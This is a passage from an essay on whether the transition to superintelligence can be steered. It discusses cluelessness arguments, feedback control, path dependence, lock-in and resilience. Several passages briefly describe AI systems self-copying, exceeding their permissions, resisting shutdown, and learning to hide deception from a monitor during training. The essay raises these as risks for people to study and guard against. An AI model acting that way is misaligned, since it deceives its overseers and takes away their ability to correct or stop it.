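Philosophers have raised a more radical doubt, called cluelessness, which is the inability to say whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. In 2000 James Lenman imagined a bandit named Richard, living in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC, who raids a village and, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman. She turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, actions that affect who is born have massive and inscrutable effects, so the foreseeable consequences of many actions are "a drop in the ocean" of their actual consequences.

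Lenman was arguing against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. He argued that if this view were true, it would be nearly impossible to tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, and since everyone can tell, the view must be false. A sceptic about steering can drop the ethical argument and keep only the claim about inscrutable effects.

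In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves agrees that distant effects neither die away nor cancel out. Helping an old lady across a road delays other people by a few seconds, which eventually changes which children they conceive, and those children will affect others in turn. If such an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, their sum will on average be about 80 units from zero, which could easily outweigh the benefit to the old lady.

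Even so, Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance, which she calls simple cluelessness, is harmless. Helping the old lady might lead to an extra dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her, and nobody has reason to think one more likely than the other. The two possibilities therefore cancel out when we compare the expected value of the two acts, and the foreseeable benefit determines which is better.

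Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no evidence to choose between them. The principle can lead to contradictions. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, you might give red a probability of one half, because the cover is either red or not red, or one in ten, because your list has ten colours. Greaves answers that only the unrestricted principle fails, and that ordinary medical statistics depends on restricted versions of it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* denies that her distinction answers the objection in the simple cases.

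Complex cluelessness arises when there are some reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable effects will tend to be substantially better than another's, some reasons to think they will tend to be substantially worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent children from dying of malaria. Saving children changes the size of the population, and the effects of that may be much larger than the benefit to the children themselves. There are reasonable arguments that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we cannot use the principle of indifference to treat them as cancelling out.

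Most serious proposals about superintelligence resemble the bednets example more than the old lady example. Research that makes AI systems more reliable may prevent accidents, but it may also make the systems more profitable and so intensify competition. Greaves suggests that a rational person might hold a set of probabilities in such cases instead of a single one. Suppose that a treaty is worth signing only if the chance that rivals will keep it is above 40 per cent, and the evidence supports any figure from 20 to 60. Under a liberal rule, a government may either sign or refuse, because neither choice is better on every permitted probability. A restrictive rule forbids both choices because each is worse on some of those probabilities, even though the government has to make one of them. Greaves leaves open the possibility that the problem is an illusion and that people should settle on a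 single probability and act on it.

Knowledge about kinds of action may also reduce the problem. In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) argued on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if nobody can trace the consequences of each act. This helps most with decisions that people have made often. Policymakers can learn from many past treaties, but none of those treaties dealt with superintelligence.

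### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

Greaves's examples assume that people can at least list the important possibilities. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) that they often cannot. By unawareness he means that people have not thought of some outcomes and describe others too coarsely to evaluate. "Misaligned AI takes over", for instance, covers an enormous range of futures. Someone who had never heard of the alignment problem might want to speed up superintelligence to protect against other dangers, and learning of that problem could reverse their view.

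*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) summarises the argument in three premises. The first is that a person is justified in preferring one act to another on impartial grounds only if they can argue that an idealised version of themselves, who could add up all the consequences for everyone, would find that the preferred act has the higher expected value. The second is that a person whose understanding is coarse enough has no such argument available. The third is that everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any two acts is that coarse. If all three are true, nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other on impartial grounds, and DiGiovanni applies this conclusion to efforts to reduce the risk from AI.

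He also does not think that the unknown considerations cancel out. When people discover a new one, they should revise their expectations about those they have not yet found, which breaks the symmetry. He notes that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, have repeatedly discovered considerations that turned an apparently good act into a bad one, or the reverse.

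*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a reply to DiGiovanni, grants that it can be extremely hard to tell what would be best, but distinguishes this from the much stronger claim that nobody could reach a reasonable judgement however carefully they investigated. Its main example is nuclear war, which people can reasonably expect to be bad overall. It also proposes that acts that look good in the short run are more likely than not to be good in the long run. A commenter objected that somebody equally thoughtful might expect survivors of a nuclear war to be wiser, and asked why anyone should trust one judgement over the other. People who misjudge cliffs die, so others have reason to trust the common opinion about cliffs, but nothing similar has tested anyone's opinion about the whole future of the universe.

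The commenter has a point about the whole future. DiGiovanni's standard is demanding, but he allows that people can trust their intuitions where they understand the mechanisms deeply and have consistently succeeded in similar situations. An engineer trying to stop a particular AI system from copying itself to another computer might meet that standard. If she succeeds, she has changed events in the direction she intended, whether or not the change is good for the universe in a million years. Much of the cluelessness argument is therefore about whether steering is worthwhile rather than whether it is possible. But DiGiovanni thinks that unawareness also affects people's estimates of how well an intervention will move the world towards a chosen state, so the argument is partly about feasibility too.

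### How the two objections conflict

A determinist expects small pushes to fade, while someone who makes the complexity objection expects them to grow. Suppose a push changes some feature of the transition by an amount d, and each later stage multiplies that change by a factor r. After n stages the change is d × rⁿ. After ten stages, less than a thousandth of the original change is left if r is one half, but the change is more than a thousand times as large if r is 2. The same feature cannot behave in both ways over the same period, so a sceptic who uses both objections has to say where each one applies. Maxwell noticed a similar split in 1873, when he cited the physicist Balfour Stewart's remark that determinists draw their arguments from stable systems.

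A sceptic can still argue that the transition is partly beyond our control and partly unpredictable. Perhaps competition makes the arrival of superintelligence inevitable, while its values and the distribution of power afterwards depend on accidents. People could then predict the arrival but not change it, and any influence they had over the rest would have unpredictable effects. In Collingridge's dilemma, the two problems occur at different times, because people know too little about a technology at first and have too little power to change it later. Answering either version requires finding features of the transition that people can influence and whose response they can predict, at least for a while.

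In *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that if genuinely chancy events are common, a routine act may change which future occurs but hardly alter the probability of each kind of future. Placing the three of diamonds on top of a deck before a fair shuffle does not change anyone's chance of drawing it. Similarly, Richard's mercy may have been necessary for Hitler himself to be born without making the rise of somebody like him any more likely.

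Shiller's argument concerns routine acts, but attempts to steer the transition need not be routine. Removing the three of diamonds from a deck changes the odds however well the dealer shuffles. A safety rule that binds every AI company for ten years is more like removing a card than moving one, provided that the rule stays in force despite everything else that happens.

Two Cold War episodes illustrate the difference between influence and steering. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped signalling charges around the Soviet submarine B-59. Its captain reportedly thought war might have begun and wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, is said to have persuaded him to surface instead. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers indicated a handful of incoming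 American missiles. He judged that a real attack would involve far more, and correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

Both men may have had an enormous influence on history, which is hard to reconcile with the view that individuals never matter. But a person can influence history without steering it. A frightened officer in Petrov's place who reported the false alarm as a real attack might have had just as much influence without intending to start a war.

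Petrov and Arkhipov did steer events, over minutes or hours. Each wanted to avoid an accidental nuclear exchange, and each had a rough but sound idea of what his next action would do. Neither needed to know how the Cold War would end. Someone who set out in 1953 to prevent the crisis of 1983 could not have known that it would depend on Petrov. The two cases are therefore good evidence that people can steer events when the outcome is minutes or hours away, but they offer no support for planning thirty years ahead.

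### Controlling a system that nobody can forecast

A short calculation shows exactly how unpredictable differs from uncontrollable. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). If x is exactly 0.75, it stays there, because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 is 0.75. If it starts at 0.750001, it is about 0.751 after ten steps, 0.717 after fifteen, 0.952 after eighteen and 0.183 after nineteen.

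Near 0.75, each step doubles the error and reverses its direction. Elsewhere errors grow faster or slower, but on average they also double. An error of one in a million therefore grows to the size of the whole range in about 20 steps, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Better measurement helps only a little, because forecasting ten steps further would require measuring x about a thousand times more accurately.

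Now suppose a controller can read x at every step and add a small correction to the next value. Let d be the distance of x above 0.75. Without a correction, the next value of d is −2d − 4d². If she adds 2d, only −4d² is left. When d is 0.01, a correction of 0.02 reduces the error to 0.0004, and the next correction, 0.0008 in the other direction, reduces it to less than a millionth.

Even if each of her readings is wrong by up to 0.001, she can hold x within about 0.002 of 0.75 for as long as she keeps intervening. A forecaster who has the same readings but never intervenes could not predict x more than about ten steps ahead.

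This also resembles the shuffled deck. If nobody intervenes, x spends about 1.5 per cent of its time within 0.01 of 0.75, for almost every starting value. A single nudge at the beginning changes every later number but not that percentage. Small corrections at every step raise the percentage to nearly 100.

The controller never looks more than one step ahead. She needs regular feedback on how far the system has moved from where she wants it, and a local model, which here is the knowledge that an error doubles and changes sign. So the complexity objection fails as a general argument, because its third step is false. People can have good reason to expect their actions to improve an outcome they could never have forecast.

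This does not prove that people can control the transition. The controller has a known equation, a measurable x and a definite target, whereas people disagree about what a good transition would be and have no single number to measure it by. But a laboratory could take the same approach to a narrower target, such as the rate at which its AI agents exceed their permissions. Its engineers would measure the rate after each change to the training and keep the changes that lower it.

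### Whether there is time for feedback

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) applies the same idea to the governance of the most advanced AI. It draws on cybernetics, the study of control and communication, in which a controller observes a system, compares it with what she intended and intervenes when the two diverge. The information has to reach her while she can still change the system's course. The paper therefore asks for evidence that people have used their power to stop something, not just that a committee exists. It also warns that the number of stops is ambiguous, since frequent stops may come from vigilant supervisors or from poor control earlier on.

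Suppose the controller's readings are still accurate to 0.001 but arrive late, so she has to work out the present value from an old one. Each step of delay doubles the error she cannot remove. If the readings are three steps old, she can keep x only within about 0.016 of the target. At seven steps, the error can reach about a quarter, which is as far above 0.75 as x can go, and she has lost control.

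How much a problem grows before a regulator responds depends on how many times it doubles during the delay. If the response takes twenty days, a problem that doubles every twenty days grows twofold, and one that doubles every two days grows about a thousandfold.

People can speed up control as well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the problem as a gap between the consequential capabilities of AI systems and the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to monitor, constrain and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever capabilities grow faster than that capacity, though the paper adds that a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate. Automatic monitors can read an agent's actions as fast as the agent takes them, and a government can decide in advance what result will halt a training run. Legislatures and treaty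 negotiations are much harder to speed up.

Speed is only part of the difficulty, because learning from feedback also requires being able to try again. Engineers can repeat training runs, security tests and limited releases many times, and most of the failures they learn from do little harm. But nobody could repeat the first release of a system able to prevent its owners from switching it off, or a decision that permanently settled who holds power. If either went badly, there might be no later chance to correct it.

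For these steps the feedback has to come from rehearsals, just as engineers test an engine hundreds of times before its one flight. Its value depends on how closely the rehearsal resembles the real event. Testing a system that cannot deceive its examiners provides little evidence about one that can. Gradual improvement would help, because each system would be only slightly more capable than the last. A sudden jump in ability would leave people relying on a local model based on much less capable systems.

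### Corrections that make things worse

The sceptic can use the same calculation to show what happens if the controller has the direction wrong and subtracts 2d where she should add it. Each step then multiplies a small error by four, so an error of one in a million grows to the size of the whole range in about ten steps instead of twenty. By the tenth step x is about 1.55, outside its original range, and it then falls towards minus infinity even if she stops interfering. Without her, x would have varied unpredictably but stayed between 0 and 1 for ever.

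AI engineers could make this kind of mistake. Suppose they train a model until their monitor no longer flags its answers as deceptive. The training might make the model more honest, but it might instead teach the model to hide its deception, in which case each round would make matters worse while the monitor flagged fewer answers. The engineers would have feedback and a local model of the training's effects, but both would be wrong, and they would grow more confident as the danger increased. This is a much better objection than the original argument from complexity because it does not assume that people cannot forecast the distant future.

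People can also investigate this objection. The controller's model does not have to be very accurate. She succeeds near 0.75 if she adds anything between d and 3d, so she can misjudge the size of the correction by almost half if she has the direction right. A few small trials would normally tell her the direction, if she can trust her readings. The engineers could plant known deceptions that they had kept out of the training and check whether the monitor still caught them. How often interventions backfire is an empirical question, and the answer is probably different for a security test than for a global treaty.

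Refusing to intervene does not avoid the problem either. A laboratory that decides not to correct its model still releases some model, and a government that passes no law leaves the decisions to others. The effects of these choices over a thousand years are just as hard to trace as the effects of intervening. DiGiovanni accepts this and concludes that action and inaction cannot be compared on impartial grounds, which gives nobody a reason to prefer inaction.

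One reader of *Cluelessness* argued in the comments that people should carry on as if they had never heard of the argument, because they get no advice from it if it is correct and their previous reasons still hold if it is mistaken. DiGiovanni answers that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people who have no idea of the total consequences of their actions. That seems right, but many of these values also favour trying to prevent a catastrophe that would kill people now alive.

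Inaction has one advantage in the calculation, because only a correction can push x out of its range. A sceptic who recommends leaving the transition alone would need to show that it, too, stays within a safe range unless someone intervenes, and its complexity does not show this. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that people may notice harm in complex systems only after path dependence, the effect of early events on where a process ends up, has made correction impossible. If the transition is too complicated for anyone to predict the effects of a safety rule, no one can predict that it will go well without one either.

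## The case that the transition can be steered

People who think the transition can be steered have to name features of it that somebody could change on purpose, and give a reason to expect the change to last. Pointing out flaws in the opposing arguments isn't enough. They usually start with path dependence. If it is strong in technology, an early push can matter for a very long time, but if it is weak, development reaches much the same place whatever people do first.

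### Replaying the history of technology

In 1989 the biologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that if the history of life were rerun with a slight change to any early event, evolution would take a radically different course. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy asks whether the same is true of technology. If history had diverged from ours soon after *Homo sapiens* evolved, would people have steam engines, railways and social media by now? Clancy asks because the answer affects how well policies can redirect innovation.

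Nobody can run the full experiment, but Clancy argues that small-scale versions of it show an effect at least big enough to notice. A rough version is to ask how many inventors had somebody else close to the same invention. (Roughly) Daily (2025) quotes a summary of Clancy's tentative estimates, in which 2 to 3 per cent of scientific discoveries are simultaneous and the chance that somebody reinvents a given invention in the next decade is perhaps 8 per cent. In the Poisson model that Simonton fitted to multiple discoveries, 2.5 per cent corresponds to an average of about 0.05 discoverers for each available discovery, so about 95 per cent of available discoveries would go unmade during the period.

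Both estimates probably understate how replaceable inventors are because, as Merton noted, researchers who are beaten to a discovery give up. They are also averages over fields that mostly attract far less effort than AI. Even so, they fit poorly with the claim that inventions generally appear soon after they become possible.

The hourglass also fits that claim poorly. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a database of more than 1,550 technologies and the links between them. People have blown glass for about 2,000 years, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after Europe's first fully mechanical clocks. As far as anyone can tell, people could have made this simple and useful device about 1,300 years before anyone did.

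Accidents also affect the form an invention takes. In 1874 the astronomer Pierre Janssen photographed the transit of Venus with a camera whose revolving mechanism came from the Colt revolver. His device inspired Étienne-Jules Marey's "photographic gun", which probably inspired the film camera that Edison's laboratory invented in 1891. Without Samuel Colt, the first film cameras might have worked differently, though someone would very likely have built one eventually.

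Clancy's next argument concerns the number of possible technologies, and Potter (2026) quotes the calculation in *Technology as a Search Problem*. Wikipedia listed 272 named equations that describe regularities in the world, such as the motion of fluids or the speed of chemical reactions. If a technology can either use or ignore each equation, there are 2²⁷² combinations, about 8 × 10⁸¹, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the universe. In *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, Clancy discusses a 1998 model by the economist Martin Weitzman in which each new idea combines two old ones. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs and two hundred make 19,900, so the number of untried combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. Researchers can explore only a tiny fraction of the combinations, and where they start may determine which ones they explore.

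But a vast space doesn't show that two histories would diverge, because information narrows it very quickly. Potter points out that each bit of information halves the space, so the answers to 272 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would single out one of 2²⁷² combinations. Nineteenth-century inventors who wanted to fly knew from watching birds and from some physics that they needed lifting surfaces, propulsion and control. Inventors in a parallel universe would have had the same physics and quite possibly something like birds. The human brain is a similar proof that AI is possible.

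### How an early lead becomes permanent

Clancy thinks that some of the options people discover get an early lead, often by accident, and then benefit from rich-get-richer effects. The economist Brian Arthur modelled this process in 1989. As EH.Net's *Path Dependence* explains, small random events give one technique a larger share of users, which makes it more valuable to the next user, so its share grows until it becomes the standard. A railway company, for instance, gains more from a track gauge that many connecting railways already use.

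Suppose people arrive one at a time to choose between techniques A and B. Half of them like A better by ten points and half like B better by ten points, but everyone also gives the leading technique one point for each user by which it leads. While neither leads by more than ten users, people follow their own tastes and the lead wanders at random. Once A leads by eleven, everyone after that chooses A, even those who like B better. The same happens with B if it gets that far ahead. One technique wins after 121 arrivals on average, and each has an even chance at the start.

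If a government signs up five users for A before anyone else arrives, A's chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to about 73 per cent. Signing up five extra users after B has won would change nothing. The government cannot forecast who will choose what, or when the contest will end, but it can tell which way its action shifts the odds and by how much. So neither determinism nor complexity prevents it from steering this contest.

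The model also shows that the government must act early and must know that A is the better technique, or it may lock in the worse one permanently. Somebody who prefers B for selfish reasons can use the same method. Path dependence gives early actors power whether or not they have good judgement, and Collingridge's warning that knowledge tends to come late applies fully here.

Clancy does not go as far as Gould, for three reasons. The useful part of the space of possible technologies may be small even though the whole is enormous, people can discover the same regularities of nature by many routes, and inventors can survey the possibilities far better than biological evolution can. He concludes that people can probably have a big effect on the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms will tend to appear eventually. This is a judgement drawn from many literatures,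 not a measurement. If he is right, a permanent end to superintelligence research looks unlikely, but people could still influence when it succeeds, which technologies come first and how the systems are designed.

Kevin Kelly would dispute at least the claim about timing. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, he cites measurable trends that he thinks do not waver when people try to shift them, chiefly Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But some trends have shifted. Clancy's *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention* describes a 2021 study by the economists Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, who estimated how efficiently the American economy turned energy into output. They found that energy-saving technology stagnated until the oil shocks of the 1970s, then improved steadily, even after energy prices fell.

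### Societies that took another path

In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas, who writes a series on technological contingency and the future of AI, looks for divergence much further back. Maas mentions Cahokia, a city near present-day St Louis that flourished about 900 years ago and dominated a complex, hierarchical society without any writing system. Pacific islanders memorized stick charts, frames that represented islands and ocean swells, to help them navigate. The Khitan, a steppe people who ruled Mongolia and part of northern China in the tenth and eleventh centuries, ran two governments side by side, one for nomads and one for settled farmers. Each society met a need that others met very differently.

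A determinist might dismiss such cases because these societies were not proper technological civilisations. Maas compares this to the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which somebody protects a generalisation by disqualifying every counterexample, and considers criteria that might justify the exclusion. Defining a civilisation as a society that developed certain technologies makes it circular to claim that all civilisations developed them. Monuments are a poor test because much of the evidence has burned. In the second century the Kushan built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall near modern Peshawar, but lightning eventually destroyed them. A test based on human welfare would exclude the technologies of oppressive states, and nobody wants to exclude those.

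Maas finds the industrial revolution the most interesting criterion. One might count only the technologies that led towards it, but historians disagree about what caused it, so nobody can say which branches were dead ends. If the cause was cheap coal, few earlier choices of technology mattered outside mining. If it was the exchange of ideas among inventors, the printing press mattered a great deal.

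This is a good argument for considering premodern evidence, but it does not settle how much weight that evidence deserves. Maas accepts that we can probably learn more from recent societies that resemble our own. He also quotes the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who thought that technical change before capitalism was more contingent because no "economic force field" guided it. The historian Peter Perdue replied that agrarian societies were hardly static. That is true, but it does not answer Heilbroner's point about direction. If Heilbroner is right, Cahokia and the stick charts show how widely technology can vary when commercial pressure is weak, but AI companies face more of that pressure than almost anyone in history.

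### Speeding up some technologies before others

If people can change the sequence of technologies, they can try differential technological development. The clearest case of a government choosing particular technologies and getting them comes from the Second World War. The US Office of Scientific Research and Development signed thousands of contracts with American firms and universities for work on radar and other technologies. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat analysed all the inventions the office funded and found that its spending permanently shifted American innovation towards the funded fields, including electronics and communications. Clusters of high-tech firms and jobs grew up around the research and kept growing until at least 1970, apparently because firms benefited from being near one another rather than from continued public funding.

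NBER's *Crisis Innovation* describes how radar work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Radiation Laboratory left behind technical knowledge, trained people and manufacturing capacity, while the armed forces remained a dependable customer. A deliberate government effort had set off a rich-get-richer effect. The officials steered radar, but they wanted to win a war, and few of them could have been aiming at the electronics industry that existed by 1970 as a result.

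Clancy cautions that need alone does not produce inventions. Radar and the atomic bomb relied on basic science from before the war, and the Covid-19 vaccines relied on decades of it. Most of the new clinical trials in 2020 tested existing drugs against the disease, and most of them failed. A government trying to speed up defences against misused AI would likewise have to work mainly with existing knowledge, and a crisis budget will achieve little if there isn't much of it.

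Renewable energy is a slower example, but it is closer to what advocates of differential development have in mind, because governments supported it partly to displace something harmful. In 2000 Germany guaranteed people who fed solar power into the grid a price well above the market rate, fixed for twenty years. Chinese manufacturers, with support from their government, built factories to meet the new demand. During the 2010s the price of solar modules fell by around 90 per cent.

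Economists often describe this fall with a learning curve, in which the price drops by about a fifth each time the total number of modules made doubles. After ten doublings the price is 0.8¹⁰ of the original, or about 11 per cent. If manufacturing experience causes the price to fall, the German subsidies made solar power cheap for everyone by adding to that experience, and governments deliberately brought forward a protective technology by years.

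But a rival explanation fits the same record. If production has doubled every two and a half years, "a fifth cheaper with each doubling" and "a fifth cheaper every two and a half years" predict identical prices. If the second explanation is right, research and techniques borrowed from the computer-chip industry would have made modules cheaper anyway, and the subsidies mainly bought expensive panels early. Lower prices also increase production, because people buy more panels when they are cheap. Only periods when production grew unusually fast or slowly can distinguish the two explanations, and even those are hard to interpret if research budgets changed at the same time. Subsidies very likely made solar power cheap sooner, but how many years sooner is still disputed.

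The process was slow, whoever is right about the cause. Clancy notes that renewable energy did not displace a significant share of fossil fuels for decades after the oil shocks. He also mentions a possible tradeoff, since labour-saving technology improved more slowly while energy technology improved, and a fixed number of researchers cannot speed up everything.

Protective technologies for AI would have to arrive much sooner. Suppose a dangerous capability is two years away and the defence against it is four years away. If AI makes all research four times faster, the capability arrives in six months and the defence in twelve. The unprotected period shrinks from two years to six months, but the danger still comes first. To reverse the order, somebody has to speed up research on the defence more than twice as much as research on the capability, and much of the acceleration may benefit both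 equally.

### Few developers and few chip makers

People may have more influence over AI than they had over solar panels, because only a few companies train the most capable systems, and these companies depend on an even narrower supply chain. The Dutch firm ASML makes nearly all the machines that print the finest circuits on chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips used for AI.

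A safety agreement is much easier to maintain among a few developers than among many. If each developer independently keeps the agreement with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them keep it is about 73 per cent with three developers and 4 per cent with thirty. Inspectors can also visit a few large factories and data centres more easily than thousands of small workshops. Limited access to chips weakens the argument from simultaneous invention, on which determinists rely heavily, because a second inventor who cannot get chips cannot replace the first.

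But the concentration that makes these firms easier for outsiders to influence also gives them the money and political weight to influence the outsiders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, treats extreme concentration of power as a danger in itself and argues that many parties, within and across countries, should keep access to the most advanced AI. Each new party with that access makes tyranny less likely but also makes a common safety rule harder to enforce. Anyone who wants both to prevent tyranny and to enforce such a rule has to decide how many developers are enough, and I know of no principled way to choose that number.

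The concentration is also not guaranteed to last. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If methods keep improving, a system that needs a giant data centre this year may later need only a modest one. Control over chips can therefore delay frontier development, but it is a poor basis for a rule that must hold for decades.

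### Lock-in, and whether early values survive competition

Even successful attempts to steer history have usually lost their effect over time, because rulers die and constitutions change. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that this could end, because artificial general intelligence would make it possible to preserve detailed values for a very long time and build institutions that competently pursued them. An AI system can run indefinitely, and its owners can store exact copies, compare them and repair any that have changed.

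Such repair could make lasting corruption much less likely. If a single copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, it will last about a century on average. If there are five copies, and each year the majority corrects the others, the chance that most of them become corrupted in the same year is about one in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent. The scheme would fail if all five copies shared a flaw from the beginning, or if the same persuasive argument corrupted them all.

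If values eventually lock in, an early choice can have a permanent effect by surviving only until then. Suppose that each year there is a 30 per cent chance that a new board, a new government or a competitor undoes a laboratory's decision about what values to give its systems. The decision has about a one in three chance of lasting three years, and about a one in 55 million chance of lasting fifty. Without lock-in, the laboratory would be wasting its time. If values lock in after three years, the decision has about a one in three chance of lasting indefinitely. The same is true of a bad decision, so lock-in raises the stakes of steering without favouring good decisions over bad ones.

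The most serious objection is the determinist's, that competition selects against values that slow growth. If scruples lower a company's growth rate by one percentage point a year, the company would take 69 years to fall to half the size of a rival that started level, and would lose little ground in a three-year transition. But the same restraint would set it back much further in an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that, on current trends, AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year once it matched human research effort. A company whose scruples cut that exponential growth rate by a tenth would have only about 38 per cent of its rival's research effort after three years.

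How much this weakens the case for steering depends on what the values require and when. A company that plans to share its winnings with the whole world can compete just as hard as one that plans to keep them, because it gives up nothing until it has winnings to share. A company that refuses to deploy a system it cannot fully monitor is at a disadvantage immediately. Competition should therefore erode precautions while leaving values about the eventual use of power largely intact. That is not very reassuring, since the precautions protect everyone else in the meantime, and outsiders can't verify an intention that requires no sacrifice today.

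### What has to be ready beforehand

If lock-in may come soon, people who want to influence it have to decide what to do first. They might leave hard problems to the AI systems of a few years from now, which will be better at research. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that superintelligence with the right goals could solve some of the challenges it brings, but other challenges will arrive before that help does, and some solutions will no longer be available by then.

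Agreements to share power are one solution with a deadline. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of controlling superintelligence, and each values a share x of the resulting wealth at √x, so that the first half is worth more to it than the second. An equal split is worth 0.71 to each, while a winner-takes-all contest has an expected value of only 0.5, so both should sign an agreement to share. Once one country has won, keeping everything is worth 1 to it, so it has no selfish reason to sign. Better AI advice at that point cannot restore the uncertainty that gave both countries a reason to share. The agreement also has to bind the winner, so the institutions that enforce it must exist before either country wins.

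Institutional reform has to start early for a different reason: people do not speed up along with technology. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and far riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove needless obstacles to using advanced AI themselves. They also want developers to build and test AI tools for reasoning, negotiation and advice, so that both government AI and these tools are in wide use when the pace picks up. They would also start work on the rights of digital beings and property claims in space, and help people understand an intelligence explosion in advance, so that officials waste less time catching up.

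Research is often easier to postpone. A problem that would take today's researchers ten years might take five months with 25 times the effort, if the work can be divided up. Early work on such a problem saves only those five months. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the acceleration to be uneven. They expect the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and other fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. So work on a protective drug that needs years of trials should start now, while work on a mathematical problem in computer security could wait.

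Alignment research fits this division badly. It may involve a lot of mathematics and programming, but people can't safely let AI systems that may be untrustworthy decide whether AI systems can be trusted. People have to do at least enough alignment research first to know when they can accept AI systems' help with the rest.

### Preparing for whatever comes

Someone might find all these targeted measures unconvincing and still think preparation is worthwhile. Muehlhauser saw in 2013 that his doubts about targeted interventions did not rule out broad ones, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now defend a similar position. They regard AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of society's transformation more than capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor set out this thesis in April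 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Kapoor and colleagues take a position between two camps. The first expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, so that institutions hardly matter. They call this view technological determinism, though it is about superintelligence's effects on society, not whether anyone can stop its arrival. They observe that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share this expectation and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. The second camp treats existing professions and rules as fixed and insists that AI fit around them. In medicine, for example, the first camp expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

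They want many kinds of defence against the dangers of AI, of which alignment is only one. They think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover. If capable models will be widely available anyway, a hospital is better off keeping backups that survive an attack than relying on nobody having the tools to attack it.

The choice between broad and targeted measures depends partly on how predictable the danger is. Suppose that a targeted measure halves the harm from one particular crisis, while a broad measure at the same price reduces the harm from any crisis by 5 per cent. If exactly one crisis will occur, and every possible crisis would be equally harmful, the targeted measure is better only when the chance of its particular crisis exceeds 10 per cent. In 2013, with superintelligence decades away, few predictions about specific failures deserved that much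 confidence. More of these predictions deserve it now that systems on the market resemble the ones people worry about.

Part of the complexity objection therefore doesn't apply to broad preparation. A hospital with spare generators does not need to know whether a storm or an AI system will cut its power. It only needs to predict that its lights will stay on if the grid fails, and it can test that prediction every month. People can also learn from smaller shocks before larger ones arrive, much as a controller uses each reading to adjust an unpredictable system.

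It does not fully avoid the objection, because DiGiovanni is worried about the same unforeseeable ripple effects that Beckstead had in mind. A government that can act quickly and competently is better at both handling a pandemic and crushing its opponents. Nobody has shown that the first effect outweighs the second over a thousand years. The case for resilience is stronger than the case for making institutions more competent in general, because people can say fairly precisely what a backup or a stockpile is for. In this respect, the best broad measures resemble targeted ones.

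Reform can also backfire much sooner than that. *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026) acknowledges the objection that organisations redesigning themselves in a hurry break controls they later miss, but replies that doing nothing is not neutral either. The proposal to clear bureaucratic obstacles to AI in government carries this risk. A slow approval process may be pointless, or it may be the only thing stopping an official from handing an important decision to an untested system.

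Society's present capacity to cope is also disputed. In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue that society can no longer consistently absorb technological shocks. They think people find destructive uses of a new technology before constructive ones, because destroying is easier than building, and that laws and norms need time to catch up. If they are right, resilience is badly needed but will be hard to build at the speed AI requires.

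Much then depends on whether Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace. They plan to test AI agents repeatedly on open-ended research, and in their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between performance on such tasks and on tasks whose results are easy to check. This evidence is relevant, but it covers only the agents they tested, and a later generation of agents could close the gap. Even if the gap lasts, AI systems could still advance quickly on the many parts of AI research where a computer can check the result.

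Slow adoption by hospitals and courts would also give little protection if the decisive events took place inside a few laboratories, which need nobody else's permission to use their own systems. Resilience helps when recovery is possible, as when a hospital restores lost records from a backup, but it is no defence against a system that could prevent every attempt at repair. That danger would still require targeted work on whether anyone builds such a system and what goals it has.

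## Technologies that were held back or redirected

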